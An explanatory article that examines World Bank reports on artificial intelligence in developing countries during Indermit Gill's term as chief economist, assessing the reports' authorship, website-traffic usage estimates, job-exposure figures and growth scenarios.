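# World Bank reports on artificial intelligence during Indermit Gill's years as chief economist, 2022–2026

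## The reports, their authors and Gill's part in them

The World Bank is an international development bank with 189 member countries. It lends to poorer countries and publishes research and statistics about them. The Bank ranks itself among the largest sources of funding and knowledge for the developing world in a job notice, *Vertical Chief Economist, Planet*. Its chief economist advises the Bank's president and heads the Development Economics vice-presidency, its research and data arm. Indermit Gill held that post from 1 September 2022 to the end of August 2026.

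Between 2022 and 2026, World Bank staff published five main works that deal with artificial intelligence (AI) in developing countries. Gill was most involved in the last, *World Development Report 2026* (2026). Gill's vice-presidency cosponsored it, and Gill signed the foreword. The Bank's digital staff, who work in a separate part of the institution, produced the other four and thanked Gill in only one of them.

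### The chief economist's office

According to the World Bank's *Development Economics* profile, the vice-presidency sets the Bank's research agenda, advises management on policy and has seven departments. The Development Data Group compiles statistics, and the Prospects Group makes the Bank's forecasts and publishes *Global Economic Prospects* twice a year. The Global Indicators Group measures business regulation and surveys firms. Two departments focus on research, and an institute maintains ties with universities and think tanks. The Development Policy Group manages research publications and flagship reports, the Bank's name for its most prominent ones. It also carries out the chief economist's priorities, according to the World Bank's *Development Policy Group* profile. One flagship is the World Development Report, which the World Bank's *Development Research Group* list of series describes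 as an annual study of one aspect of development.

Gill had led an earlier report in that series, the 2009 edition on economic geography, according to the official World Bank biography. It also credits Gill with introducing the idea of the "middle-income trap", in which countries stagnate after reaching a certain level of income. Gill taught public policy at Duke University from 2016 to 2021 and then ran the Bank's vice-presidency for Equitable Growth, Finance, and Institutions. The biography's list of Gill's subjects includes debt, green growth, labour markets, poverty and inequality, but not AI.

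In May 2026 the Bank's president, Ajay Banga, told staff in a memo that Gill would retire at the end of August. In the parts of the memo that The American Bazaar reported, Banga praised Gill's work on debt transparency and on research into small states, industrial policy and climate resilience, but did not mention AI. The Bank's AI report was not published until three months later.

On 16 September the World Bank (2026) named Michael Kremer as its next chief economist, who took office on 1 October. Kremer, a development economist at the University of Chicago, shared the 2019 Nobel Prize in economics for experiments on ways to relieve poverty, and has worked on AI weather forecasts for farmers. Kremer had been one of the 17 members of the academic advisory committee for the 2026 report, Gill's last flagship.

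### Five works in order of publication

- The World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2023* (2024) opened a new series on how far digital technology has spread, and on who makes it and who uses it. AI fills the last of five chapters, where the authors ask whether it will prove a blessing or a curse for low- and middle-income countries. The Bank released the report on 5 March 2024 with a press notice, the World Bank's *Accelerated by COVID and AI, Global Digital Landscape Remains Uneven* (2024).
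- In August 2024 Liu and Wang (2024), in *Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?*, asked who uses generative AI (AI that produces text, images, audio or code, usually in answer to a request), in which countries, and which national traits go with heavier use.
- In October 2025 Liu, Huang and Wang (2025), in *Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?*, kept the title, repeated the exercise and asked what had changed by the middle of that year.
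- In the World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* (2025), which has data up to July 2025, the digital staff gave a whole volume to AI. They asked whether it can work for development and what a country must have in place first.
- In the World Bank's 2026 report, published in August 2026, the team asked what AI means for the 6.8 billion people in low- and middle-income countries, and what governments there should do about it.

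Some of the vocabulary is common to all five. Their authors compare countries by income group, and the groups come from Gill's old vice-presidency whoever happens to be writing. On 1 July each year the Development Data Group sorts economies into low, lower-middle, upper-middle and high income, using gross national income per person in the previous calendar year. For the twelve months to June 2026 the World Bank set these limits:

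| Income group | Gross national income per person, 2024 |
|---|---|
| Low | $1,135 or less |
| Lower-middle | $1,136 to $4,495 |
| Upper-middle | $4,496 to $13,935 |
| High | more than $13,935 |

"Developing" countries, in what follows, are all those below the high-income line.

The income limits change with inflation, and countries move from one group to another. According to the World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026), six countries moved up in July 2026. Viet Nam and the Philippines went from lower-middle to upper-middle income because their economies grew. Togo left the low-income group mainly because a census had cut the estimate of its population by 11.7 percent, which raised its measured income per head. The changes matter for the AI reports because Viet Nam and the Philippines are both heavy users of ChatGPT, the chatbot of the American company OpenAI. A lower-middle-income total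 from 2025 is therefore not strictly comparable with one that uses the new groups.

The World Bank's 2025 report acknowledges that AI has no settled definition. It uses the term for everything from speech recognition to robots, but is mostly about generative AI. The other main kind, according to the glossary of the World Bank's 2026 report, is predictive AI, which uses data to forecast outcomes such as crop yields or assign scores such as credit risk. The distinction matters when comparing these works because the usage papers cover only visits to generative tools, so their figures leave out, for example, a farmer's use of forecasts from a predictive model.

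Two more terms recur. Compute is the processing power, from chips, servers and data centres, that developers need to train AI models and users need to run them. A general-purpose technology is one that affects the whole economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions, as steam power, electricity and the internet did. The 2026 team describe AI as a general-purpose technology and rely heavily on the comparison with earlier ones.

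### Who made them

Yan Liu, a senior economist in the World Bank's digital department, worked on all five. The department was called the Digital Development Global Practice in 2024, the Digital Transformation Vertical in October 2025 and the Digital and AI Vertical by February 2026. The Bank now uses "vertical" to mean a department that covers one subject across all regions.

Liu led the 2023 report under Christine Zhenwei Qiang, then director of the Digital Development Global Practice. All nine members of the core team worked in that practice, and colleagues in finance and governance contributed. The World Bank (2024) listed Liu as team leader for a seminar in Tokyo that May. Axel van Trotsenburg, the Bank's senior managing director, signed the foreword. The team thanked four colleagues for their guidance and support, and Gill was not one of them. The team promised an annual series, but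 the seminar slides on the World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2023* (2024) already described it as biennial, and the second edition came out in 2025.

Much the same people produced that second edition. Liu led again under Qiang, by now global director for digital foundations, and van Trotsenburg again wrote the foreword. The core team of six included He Wang, Liu's co-author on both usage papers. The two projects also share data. The World Bank's 2025 report opens with shares of internet users on ChatGPT that match those Liu and colleagues published. This time the team did thank Gill, as one of six people whose "guidance and support" it appreciated, but the thanks don't show how much he did. The chapter credits are better evidence because they list who wrote each chapter and who supplied material for it. Liu wrote or co-wrote the overview and four of the six chapters, and Gill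 is not listed among the authors or contributors.

*World Development Report 2026* was led differently. Its director, Gaurav Nayyar, had reviewed both digital reports internally and came from the vice-presidency that Gill had run before 2022. Two outside economists, Susan Athey of Stanford and Ufuk Akcigit of the University of Chicago, served as academic leads, Akcigit until 30 June 2026. Gill and Somik Lall, the vice-presidency's director of strategy, gave "overall guidance".

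The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026 Team Members* (February 2026) describes the report as the work of the Development Economics vice-presidency, with members from elsewhere. The published acknowledgments list Development Economics and the Digital and AI vice-presidency as cosponsors. The core team's membership fits the second description better. Of its 13 members, five came from Development Economics and three, including Liu, from the digital side. The other five worked in departments such as legal affairs, governance and trade. Even the report closest to Gill was therefore a joint product, and it drew on people who had spent years on the earlier reports.

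The team consulted widely, including with companies that sell AI. Google's head of global affairs and public policy sat on the high-level advisory panel, alongside ministers from Saudi Arabia, Morocco and Nigeria. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the many organisations that gave input. Meta and Microsoft had also taken part in consultations for the 2025 report. The lists of names don't show whether any of this advice changed the conclusions, but the companies' involvement is relevant to questions of how much AI poor countries should buy and from whom.

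According to the World Bank's disclosure statement, the team used versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek to code and label unstructured data, and an in-house chat tool to help clarify and shorten earlier drafts. The authors take responsibility for all the analytical judgements.

### Whose views they state

All three books carry a notice that they are the work of World Bank staff with outside contributions, and that their findings, interpretations and conclusions do not necessarily reflect the views of the Bank, its board of executive directors or the member governments the directors represent. The Bank also does not guarantee the accuracy of the data. The notice applies equally to *World Development Report 2026*, although it is a flagship report with a foreword by the chief economist. "The World Bank found" therefore means that a staff team found something and the Bank chose to publish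 it.

The two usage papers are even further from an official position. Both belong to the Policy Research Working Paper series, which the Bank uses to circulate work in progress. According to the series notice, the conclusions are "entirely those of the authors", and publishing quickly takes priority over polish.

The World Bank's Policy Research Working Paper Team coordinates publication of the series. The Bank's description of the team does not name its department, but it very probably sits within the Development Economics vice-presidency, because the Development Policy Group manages the Bank's research publications and the Development Research Group presents the series alongside its own output. That would make Gill's staff the publishers of the usage papers, but it would not change who wrote them. According to the Bank, the series is open only to its staff and consultants, and both papers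 list the digital unit as their source. Kamal Siblini, the unit's acting manager, authorised the second paper for distribution.

Working papers do pass some checks. Under a strict rule that Jones describes in *The World Bank's Reproducible Research Initiative*, authors in the series must supply the code, data and documentation that a third party would need to reproduce their results. Two Bank reviewers, Pilipentseva and Singh, applied this test to the second usage paper in September 2025. They report in *Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?* (2025) that they ran the code on a new computer and reproduced every exhibit accurately. The first paper was published in the journal *World Development* in 2026, according to *Who on earth is using Generative AI?* (2026), a page on the course website Writing, Rhetoric, and AI. A successful rerun shows that the published charts and tables follow from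 the data but not that the data are right, and both papers use a private company's estimates of web traffic.

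## Counting the users of generative AI from website traffic

Liu and Wang wanted to compare the use of generative AI across countries, but good surveys existed mainly in rich countries and differed in their questions and dates. They used website traffic instead, because Semrush, a private web-analytics company, estimates it the same way almost everywhere.

### How the method works

Semrush uses server logs, tracking codes on websites, and the browsing records of large panels of internet users, which together cover about 25 billion web addresses a day. Its machine-learning models turn this data into monthly totals. The models are proprietary, so outside researchers can't check this step.

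Liu and Wang built their country figures in four steps:

1. They listed websites made specifically for generative AI, checked what each one did, and kept the 40 with the most traffic in March 2024. They left out sites that only contain some AI features, such as the search engine Bing.
2. For each site they downloaded Semrush's monthly estimates of visits, unique users and time per visit, from January 2022 to March 2024.
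3. They took Semrush's split of these totals by country, which relies on each visitor's IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection.
4. They divided a country's visits by its number of internet users, to see how heavily people who are already online use the tools.

Liu and Wang used Google Trends, an index of how often people search for a word, mainly as a check. It isn't an input to these estimates. In their revised version of March 2025, they found that when searches for "ChatGPT" rose by 10 percent in a country, Semrush's estimate of visits rose by about 6 percent. This supports Semrush's trend within each country, but it does little to show whether Semrush's levels are accurate between countries, and the estimated gap between rich and poor countries depends on those levels.

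They also used Google Trends to look for changes in search habits. They asked ChatGPT for 30 verbs that generative AI was likely to affect, and found that searches for "learn" fell where use of ChatGPT rose. Most of the other words had no significant link with ChatGPT use, and one or two of some 30 words can show a significant link by chance.

### The first snapshot, March 2024

The 40 tools drew nearly 3 billion visits in March 2024, and ChatGPT received 82.5 percent of them. Sixteen months after its release, ChatGPT had visitors in 209 of 218 economies. Google had about 70 times as many visits as ChatGPT.

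Generative AI users were younger, more educated and more often male than internet users in general. Women made up 33 percent of ChatGPT's users but 48 percent of Google's. Nearly half of chatbot users had a college degree, compared with 40 percent of Google users. Semrush infers these traits from browsing behaviour, so these figures are less certain than the visit counts. ChatGPT's traffic fell by about 40 percent at weekends and came mostly from desktop computers, which led Liu and Wang to conclude that people used it mainly for work and study.

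### Country traits that go with heavier use

To see which national traits went with use, Liu and Wang fitted an equation to monthly data for 178 economies, leaving out mainland China:

ln(visits) = a × ln(population) + b × (share of people online) + c × ln(income per person) + d × (share of young adults) + other traits + month effect + error

With only the four basic traits included, a country with 10 percent higher income per person had about 5 percent more ChatGPT visits. Adding broadband, the make-up of the economy, and education and skills almost eliminated the link with income. Faster broadband, a larger service sector, more white-collar jobs and higher literacy all went with heavier use. English-speaking countries had about 25 percent more visits than otherwise similar countries, but this pattern did not hold for Google.

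These are correlations, and Liu and Wang say they don't claim causes. The Philippines, for example, has many English speakers, a large outsourcing industry and heavy use of ChatGPT, and a comparison between countries can't show how much English would matter without the industry. Liu and Wang used traits measured in 2022 or earlier, so that ChatGPT could not have influenced them, but something else could still have caused both the traits and the use. Figures on digital skills existed for only 91 economies. Liu and Wang predicted the rest, about half the sample, from income and population, so for those economies the measure of digital skills partly reflects income.

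The paper recommends investing in digital infrastructure and skills and making AI work in more languages. This "sounds like a general prescription for development policy", as sex-drugs-economics notes in *Who on earth has been using generative AI?* (2026), a blog review of the journal version. The regressions don't show which investment would raise use most.

### What changed by 2025

For the update, Liu, Huang and Wang kept the 40 tools, added 20 and extended the data to May 2025. They compared April 2024 with April 2025, because ChatGPT changed its web address in May 2024 and Semrush briefly counted some visits twice. They also downloaded the whole series again in June 2025, since Semrush sometimes changes its algorithm and revises its past figures to match. The revisions can be large. In their conference slides from April 2025, Liu and Wang put ChatGPT's users in April 2024 at 500 million,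 but the new download has 391 million for the same month.

The paper found that competition had grown, with nine new entrants among the 60 tools. Two of them, China's DeepSeek and xAI's Grok, were already in the top five. ChatGPT still led with 77 percent of visits. Most of the difference from the 82.5 percent in the first paper comes from the longer list of tools and the new download of the data. On the new data, ChatGPT's share was already 78 percent in April 2024.

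Use also grew very fast. Visits to ChatGPT rose by 113 percent in a year to 4.5 billion a month. The authors split this growth into two parts with a simple identity:

visits per internet user = (ChatGPT users ÷ internet users) × (visits ÷ ChatGPT users)

The number of users rose by 42 percent, and each user visited 50 percent more often. The average visit roughly doubled, from 7 to 15 minutes.

The fourth finding is that high-income countries pulled further ahead:

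| Income group | Internet users on ChatGPT, April 2024 | Internet users on ChatGPT, April 2025 | Visits per user, April 2025 | Growth in visits per internet user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 17.3% | 24.3% | 8.0 | 119% |
| Upper-middle | 4.2% | 5.8% | 7.8 | 98% |
| Lower-middle | 3.9% | 4.7% | 8.2 | 68% |
| Low | 0.26% | 0.68% | 12.4 | 271% |

ChatGPT users in middle-income countries use it about as often as those in rich countries, and users in the poorest countries use it more often. The paper suggests that the few users in low-income countries are unusually motivated or ask questions on behalf of others. The gap between rich and poor countries is therefore mostly in how many people use ChatGPT.

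The gap between high- and lower-middle-income countries widened by any measure. The gap between high- and low-income countries grew from 17 to nearly 24 percentage points but narrowed as a ratio, from about 66 to 1 to about 36 to 1.

The same issue affects the paper's regression on income and growth, which measures growth as visits added per person, not as a percentage increase. On that measure, a country with 10 percent higher income per person added about 6 percent more ChatGPT visits per person, holding internet access and broadband speed constant. The paper contrasts this with a much weaker link for Google, but it measures Google's growth as a ratio, so the two results can't be compared directly. The regression also leaves out education, English and the make-up of the economy, the traits that had accounted for the effect of income in 2024, so the link with income may reflect those traits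 instead.

Some chatbots draw most of their traffic from their home markets. Le Chat, from the French company Mistral, drew 69 percent of its traffic from Europe, and the Chinese chatbot Doubao drew more than 90 percent from China. The paper presents this as suggestive evidence that language and culture shape which tools people choose. DeepSeek, also Chinese, fits the pattern less well. By April 2025, only 20 percent of its visits came from China, while 44 percent came from high-income countries.

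### From internet users to people

The figures above leave out everyone who is offline, and most people in low-income countries are. In 2024, according to the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, 93 percent of people in high-income countries were online and 27 percent in low-income countries. Multiplying the two shares gives use among the whole population:

- High-income countries: 24% × 93% = about 22 percent of people
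- Low-income countries: 0.7% × 27% = about 0.2 percent of people

The gap is roughly 34 to 1 among internet users and about 118 to 1 among all people, so lack of internet access multiplies it by about 3.4. If everyone were connected and new internet users behaved like existing ones, the gap would still be about 34 to 1.

The result is only a rough guide, because it rests on an estimated 0.7 million ChatGPT users in all low-income countries combined, and small changes in that estimate change the ratio a lot. *Inequalities in Use of and Exposure to Artificial Intelligence* (Mahler, Wang and Weber, 2026) cites the 2025 paper and Semrush for a gap of nearly 50 to 1 in visits per internet user in May 2025. The 2025 paper's own figures for April imply about 24 to 1. He Wang co-wrote both, and the later article doesn't explain the difference.

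### Did middle-income countries ever supply half the traffic?

The 2024 paper puts middle-income countries' share of ChatGPT's traffic at about half, though its abstract gives the share as more than half. Based on the 2025 paper's visit totals, their share was about 42 percent in April 2025. Together, the papers suggest that the share fell steeply in a year.

Most of that fall comes from the new download. In the revised data, the middle-income share was already about 44 percent in April 2024, one month after the first paper's snapshot. Semrush's estimate for Indonesia was 88 million visits in March 2024 in the old data and 46 million in April 2024 in the new. The estimate for the Philippines fell from 94 million to 72 million, while Germany's rose from 68 million to 77 million. Real use is very unlikely to have shifted that much in a month. The only comparable shares, both from the revised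 data, show a small decline from 44 to 42 percent.

The claim that middle-income countries supplied most of the traffic therefore doesn't hold for spring 2024 in the newer data. Those data better support the related claim that these countries use AI heavily for the size of their economies. India still had about half as many ChatGPT visits as the United States, with a GDP about 14 percent as large. But India also has more than four times as many people, so its large total is compatible with light use per person.

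### What the traffic data miss

Semrush counts mobile app traffic only where it can observe it, and neither paper reports how much it misses. The missing traffic probably makes poorer countries look further behind than they are. In their March 2025 revision, Liu and Wang found that phone traffic to ChatGPT was heavier in poorer countries when they held other traits constant.

The data also exclude AI inside other software, such as phone assistants and office programs, and companies' direct connections to AI models. Liu, Huang and Wang acknowledge that such use is growing quickly and that they can't measure it. Its effect on the gap is unclear, though firms in rich countries probably account for much of this use.

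VPNs can route a connection through another country, so visits can be counted in the wrong country. The paper describes this as a problem mainly for small economies. A person with several devices may also be counted as several users. Either problem could help explain why Singapore tops the 2025 ranking, with 75 percent of its internet users using ChatGPT.

China is the largest gap in the data. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT there, and Semrush has little data from Baidu, the main Chinese search engine. Semrush recorded 1.5 million visits to Baidu's Ernie Bot in March 2024, while Baidu reported 200 million users the next month. China also distorts the figures for income groups. The 2025 figures imply that upper-middle-income countries have about 2.2 billion internet users, roughly half of them in China. Without China, about 11 percent of that group's internet users would be on ChatGPT, instead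 of 5.8 percent.

### Newer figures from Microsoft

Microsoft separately estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who have used a generative AI product in a given period. The estimate includes several companies' tools and is based on anonymised activity on Microsoft's own platforms, scaled up to each country's population. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) reports shares of 24.7 percent in the Global North and 14.1 percent in the Global South for the second half of 2025. By the second quarter of 2026, the shares were 28.8 and 16.2 percent, according to *微软报告* (2026) from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

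The direction agrees with Liu, Huang and Wang's finding. The percentage-point gap widened from 10.6 to 12.6, while the ratio stayed close to 1.8 to 1. The ratio is far smaller than theirs mainly because the Global South combines middle-income countries with the poorest. Microsoft also found in its *AI Diffusion Report* that use is lower where people mostly speak languages with little digital text, even after adjusting for income and internet access. That fits the link with English in the 2024 paper.

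The estimates agree less closely for individual countries. Microsoft put Singapore at 60.9 percent in late 2025, counting several tools, so the estimate of 75 percent for ChatGPT alone earlier that year looks too high. The United Arab Emirates led Microsoft's ranking but was not among the top 30 in the 2025 paper's table of ChatGPT visits per internet user.

Microsoft's data don't establish how many people use AI in the poorest countries. Where the company has too little data, it assigns a country the average for its region, and Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) notes that this affects many countries in Sub-Saharan Africa. Mahler and colleagues cite a Microsoft estimate of under 10 percent for most of that region, which is consistent with 0.2 percent or a figure many times higher. They also cite data from Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot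 Claude, in which usage scores in poorer countries are about a tenth of those in rich ones.

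## World Development Report 2026 and Gill's case for it

The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026: The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* covers how AI could affect jobs, growth, public services and politics in developing countries. Gill's foreword is more optimistic than much of the evidence in the chapters, particularly on growth.

### Adopt, adapt, then advance

Nayyar's team explains AI's effect on development through the technology's capabilities, the concentration of the industry, and the complements AI needs to work well.

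AI's capabilities matter because poor countries have too few experts, and AI can do or help with expert work. Sub-Saharan Africa had 2.9 physicians per 10,000 people in 2019, against a world average of 16.7. Control of the most advanced models and chips is concentrated in a handful of companies, most of them in the United States and China. The team expected five American companies to spend more than $750 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, more than Argentina's annual output. Other countries therefore depend on technology they don't control, but they can use and modify models without paying to develop them.

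The complements include electricity, internet access, skills and local data. They overlap heavily with the four foundations for AI in the World Bank's 2025 report, which are connectivity, compute, context (local data and content) and competency (digital skills). The 2026 report adds institutions and good conditions for new businesses.

A country can then adopt existing tools, adapt tools to local needs, or advance the technology by building frontier models, the most capable of their time. Adoption comes first because it is the cheapest and quickest, but Gill makes adaptation "the mainstay" of the strategy in his foreword. Few countries can afford to build frontier models, and imported tools often work badly without changes. A British model for sorting suspected COVID-19 patients performed much worse on data from Viet Nam, where the patients were different. An AI tool that screens for diabetic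 eye disease rejected more than a fifth of nurses' images because the lighting in their clinics didn't match the lighting in the training images.

Adaptation takes more computing power, data and technical skill than adoption, so the countries that most need adapted tools are often the least able to make them. By June 2026 more than 80 countries had published a national AI strategy, but only one of 25 low-income countries, Rwanda, had. The team proposes small AI as a partial answer, meaning cheap tools that do narrow tasks on the phones people already have.

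### Gill's statements on AI

In January 2020, before Gill became chief economist, the Brookings Institution published his commentary "Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence in 2030 Will Rule the World Until 2100". The World Development Report 2026 team cites it, along with other work, for how long earlier technologies took to reach poorer countries: about 80 years for the steam engine, 40 for electricity and 20 for computers and the internet. By 2026 Gill was advising developing countries to ignore the race for leadership in AI and use what it produced.

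In June 2026 Gill's main concern was weak growth. According to David Marsh, chairman of the London think tank OMFIF, Gill's foreword to that month's *Global Economic Prospects* concluded that the 2020s would be a wasted decade. Gill's deputy, Ayhan Kose, and a co-author prepared AI growth scenarios for the same publication. In the 2026 team's summary of these scenarios, low- and middle-income countries risk falling further behind if they can't create the conditions for wide adoption of AI.

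Gill was much more hopeful about AI itself on 20 July, in the discussion transcribed in OMFIF's *Looking back, looking forward* (2026). Gill said that electricity had added about one percentage point a year to growth and information technology about half as much, and that early estimates put AI between the two. With modest take-up, AI could return the world economy to the growth rates of the 2010s, and in the high case to those of the 2000s. Many of the gains would not come until the 2030s, and then only "if these countries play this right".

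Gill also argued that AI should threaten fewer workers in developing countries. He said the American companies that build huge data centres must show investors a return, usually by helping customers spend less on skilled labour. Elsewhere, investments are smaller and more spread out, so AI is more likely to help people do their existing work, at least in "90% of the economy". Udaibir Das, OMFIF's vice chair, then asked who would pay for AI in the poorest countries. Gill did not answer the question and instead advised young economists not to import rich countries' debates wholesale.

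On 4 August the World Bank (2026) released the report with a statement from Gill that AI had "thrown developing economies a lifeline". Gill said these economies did not need large models or big data centres, but they had to hurry. The foreword repeats the lifeline image and lists dangers including the loss of call-centre jobs, electricity and water shortages, dependence on foreign technology, and political repression.

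In the July talk, the August statement and the foreword, Gill said the benefits depend on what governments do. The predicted dates are less consistent. Gill put many of the gains in the 2030s, but two weeks later the press release said that AI could raise developing countries' growth significantly before the end of the 2020s.

In a less qualified claim, Gill wrote in the foreword that developing economies, as a rule, have "more to gain—and less to fear" from AI than richer ones. The chapters support "less to fear" better than "more to gain".

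### Two sets of job figures

The World Bank team uses an index from the International Labour Organization (ILO) to estimate how many jobs generative AI could affect. ILO researchers scored 3,123 tasks in 436 occupations by how far generative AI could automate them. They then graded each occupation's exposure by its tasks' average score and how much those scores varied. The World Bank team treats jobs with high exposure as open to automation and jobs with medium exposure as ones where AI would more likely help the worker.

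| Share of jobs | Low- and middle-income countries | High-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| Open to automation | 4.5% | 14.2% |
| Likely to benefit from AI's help | 16.2% | 18.7% |
| Total exposed | 20.7% | 32.9% |
| Open to automation, according to Gill's foreword | less than 10% | more than 33% |

The press release uses the figures in the first two rows. The foreword's two figures appear in neither the overview nor chapter 4, which covers jobs and growth. Its figure for developing countries, less than a tenth, is correct but imprecise, since the actual share is 4.5 percent. Its figure for high-income countries, "more than a third", does not match 14.2 percent. The closest figure is total exposure in high-income countries, which is just under a third, and more than half of that is in jobs where AI would help. If the foreword's number came from that figure, Gill compared automation in poor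 countries with all exposure in rich ones.

Another possible source is a looser definition of exposure. The team notes that researchers who count every occupation above the median score as exposed report much larger shares. The press release's pair of figures is safer to quote because the report explains how the team calculated it.

Either pair supports the idea that fewer jobs are at risk in developing countries, but neither shows that these countries have more to gain, because the share of jobs that AI could help with is slightly lower there too.

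Some evidence on hiring also supports Gill. In a background paper covering 84 economies, Huang and colleagues found that postings for jobs that AI could easily replace fell sharply in high-income countries after ChatGPT's release. In the other countries, the effect was much smaller and not statistically significant.

But the losses may fall on jobs that matter a great deal to poor countries. In South Asia, generative AI has cut monthly job listings by about 20 percent in the white-collar occupations it can most easily replace. On one large freelance website, the number of jobs going to developing countries fell 39 percent in 2025, although other studies find no effect on outsourcing or even an increase. Outsourcing employs about 1.3 million people in the Philippines. In Kenya, knowledge-intensive services such as finance and information technology provided only 2 percent of jobs but 19 percent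 of growth between 2006 and 2019.

The low exposure figures are also based on current jobs and current AI. Developing countries have fewer exposed jobs largely because more of their people do manual work, and workers tend to leave that work as countries grow richer. The team projects that 25 percent of employment in low- and middle-income countries will be exposed by 2035 in its moderate scenario, and more than half if AI spreads to routine manual tasks.

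### What firms say they use

Gill also cites a new World Bank survey as evidence that the opportunity is real. The Bank asked more than 4,200 firms in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, Thailand and the United States about AI. Averages for the six developing countries weight each country equally.

| Share of firms using | Six developing countries | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots, firms with 5–19 workers | 17% | 24% |
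| Chatbots, firms with 20 or more workers | 27% | 51% |
| Chatbots, all firms surveyed | 20% | 34% |
| AI agents or automated processes, all firms surveyed | 10% | 24% |

The foreword says that one in five small firms uses chatbots, but that is the share for firms of all sizes. The figure for small firms is 17 percent, about one in six. Gill is right that small firms are only modestly behind their American counterparts. Larger firms are much further behind, and firms of every size are much further behind in using AI agents, which carry out a series of steps on their own. Most firms that use AI use it for simple work such as finding information, drafting and translation.

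Rates also differed widely across the six countries. Firms in Kenya and Nigeria reported rates similar to those in the United States, while firms in the other four reported lower rates. None of the six is a low-income country. The survey covers only formal firms with at least five workers, but more than half of workers in low- and lower-middle-income countries are self-employed. The results therefore provide little evidence about street traders or small farmers, who are central to Gill's case.

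AI adoption was 20 percent among firms in developing countries and 34 percent among American firms that answered the same questions. The World Bank's 2025 report had put adoption among firms in advanced economies at about 8 percent, but that doesn't mean developing countries have overtaken rich ones. The survey is newer, and its chatbot figure counts any firm that has recently used one in its business, which is a low bar. Counting only agents and automated processes halves the rate in developing countries. Because the definition matters this much, comparing the two reports' figures can't show how fast adoption has grown.

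Using a chatbot does not always help. In a Kenyan trial, an AI adviser improved results for small businesses that were already doing well and made them worse for those that were struggling. The weaker businesses more often followed generic advice that didn't suit them.

### The growth scenarios

The growth estimates behind Gill's optimism start from a simple rule that economists call Hulten's theorem:

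gain in economy-wide productivity ≈ average gain on the tasks AI affects × those tasks' share of GDP

The economist Daron Acemoglu used this approach for the United States and found a total productivity gain of only 0.66 percent over ten years. Others made more generous assumptions and found much larger effects. The World Bank team extended the method to 52 countries. If exposure and adoption stay as they are, the team expects productivity to rise more than twice as much in advanced economies as in emerging and developing ones.

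Kose and his co-author used these productivity gains to estimate potential growth, the pace an economy can sustain. Without AI, potential growth in the 2020s averages 1.2 percent a year in advanced economies and 4.1 percent in emerging and developing ones. In the most optimistic scenario, the rates are 3.6 and 4.9 percent. The report came out more than halfway through the decade, so these figures are more useful for gauging the size of the boost than for forecasting growth in the 2020s.

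In the best case, AI adds 0.8 percentage points a year to growth in developing countries, which is within the range Gill gave in July. Advanced economies gain 2.4 points. Poorer countries would grow faster than they would without AI but catch up more slowly, because their lead in growth would shrink from 2.9 points to 1.3.

Gill hopes for a return to the growth of the 2000s, but on the same numbers, the best AI scenario returns emerging and developing economies only to their potential growth rate of the 2010s. At OMFIF, he put that rate at about 5 percent, down from about 6 percent in the 2000s. If the world as a whole is to match the 2000s, much of the acceleration will have to come from rich countries.

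Gill also wrote that even in the worst-case estimates, developing economies would grow faster than they did in the early 2020s. The worst case is this favorable partly because the method adds up productivity gains on individual tasks and does not subtract the harm from cyberattacks, political repression or lost outsourcing contracts, so its lowest result is a small gain. The method therefore can't rule out that AI leaves some countries worse off.

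Gill's call for urgency has better support. Lower adoption explains about two-thirds of the productivity gap between the two groups, and lower exposure explains the rest. Policy can influence adoption, while exposure depends on the kinds of work people do. Even so, in the team's most likely scenario, the difference in the share of people using AI grows from 24 percentage points to 46 by 2035. The team also sees a "high probability" that AI will increase inequality between countries.

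Some developing countries can also gain by making the equipment that AI needs. The largest exporters among them are China, Mexico, Malaysia, Viet Nam and Thailand. The report gives inconsistent figures for developing countries' share of world exports of this equipment. The overview puts it at about half, but chapter 4 puts it at about a third, or 39 percent on a narrower definition. A few countries and firms keep most of the profit.

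### Better services, if the tools work

Another argument for "more to gain" is that a diagnosis in a district without a doctor may be worth far more than a faster email in an office, and growth figures could miss much of that value. Gill relies on this idea in his August statement, where he promises better medical care, education, courts and farming advice for millions.

The foreword cites several uses of AI. In Bangladesh, AI-generated medical imaging raised the number of patients screened each day for diabetic eye disease by 40 percent. In the Indian state of Telangana, AI weather forecasts saved some farmers as much as $560. Rori, an AI maths tutor in Ghana, also did well in a trial. But an AI system in Bangladesh that used phone data to choose poor households for cash transfers was less accurate than traditional methods.

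Rigorous evidence is scarce, especially in health. A review that the World Bank team uses began with 9,762 studies of AI in digital health. Only 57 had tested a tool for frontline care with real patients and staff in places with few resources. Just 17, about 0.2 percent of the studies, offered causal evidence about health, quality of care or efficiency. The other tools may still work, but a health minister has little evidence for choosing one.

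Gill's policy advice is more cautious than the August statement. The foreword recommends using predictive AI in back offices, rather than generative AI at the front line, to extend public services. Kenya's courts, for example, use an algorithm to assign more than 10,000 cases a year to mediators.

Adaptation also depends on developers continuing to release models that others can download and modify. The share of notable new models that are open has fallen steadily since 2020. Models already released remain usable, and small ones have become far more capable, so it should still be possible to build many narrow tools. But if the trend continues, developing countries will have fewer of the newest models to adapt and will rely more on companies that can change their prices or withdraw access.

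### Leaving doom to the rich world

Near the end of the foreword, Gill tells developing countries to let the rich world "agonize over whether AI will one day doom humanity". He thinks they should ask whether they will again be late to a technological revolution. Britain was about four times as rich per person as India at the start of the Industrial Revolution and ten times as rich by the end of the 20th century. Gill concludes from this that developing countries would lose too much by standing aside.

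At OMFIF, Gill made the more general argument that rich countries' worries about AI do not all apply to poorer ones. That is a good argument about jobs, because the risk depends on the work people do, but a much weaker one about dangers that cross borders. If an advanced AI system caused a global catastrophe, countries that had never built or bought one would suffer too.

Gill's advice makes more sense as a division of labour, since most developing countries have no frontier developers to regulate and their officials have urgent problems at home. Yet the World Bank team urges these governments to take an active part in international talks on AI rules, and finds them underrepresented in most efforts outside the United Nations. A government that leaves the largest risks to others gives up some of its say over how the world handles them.

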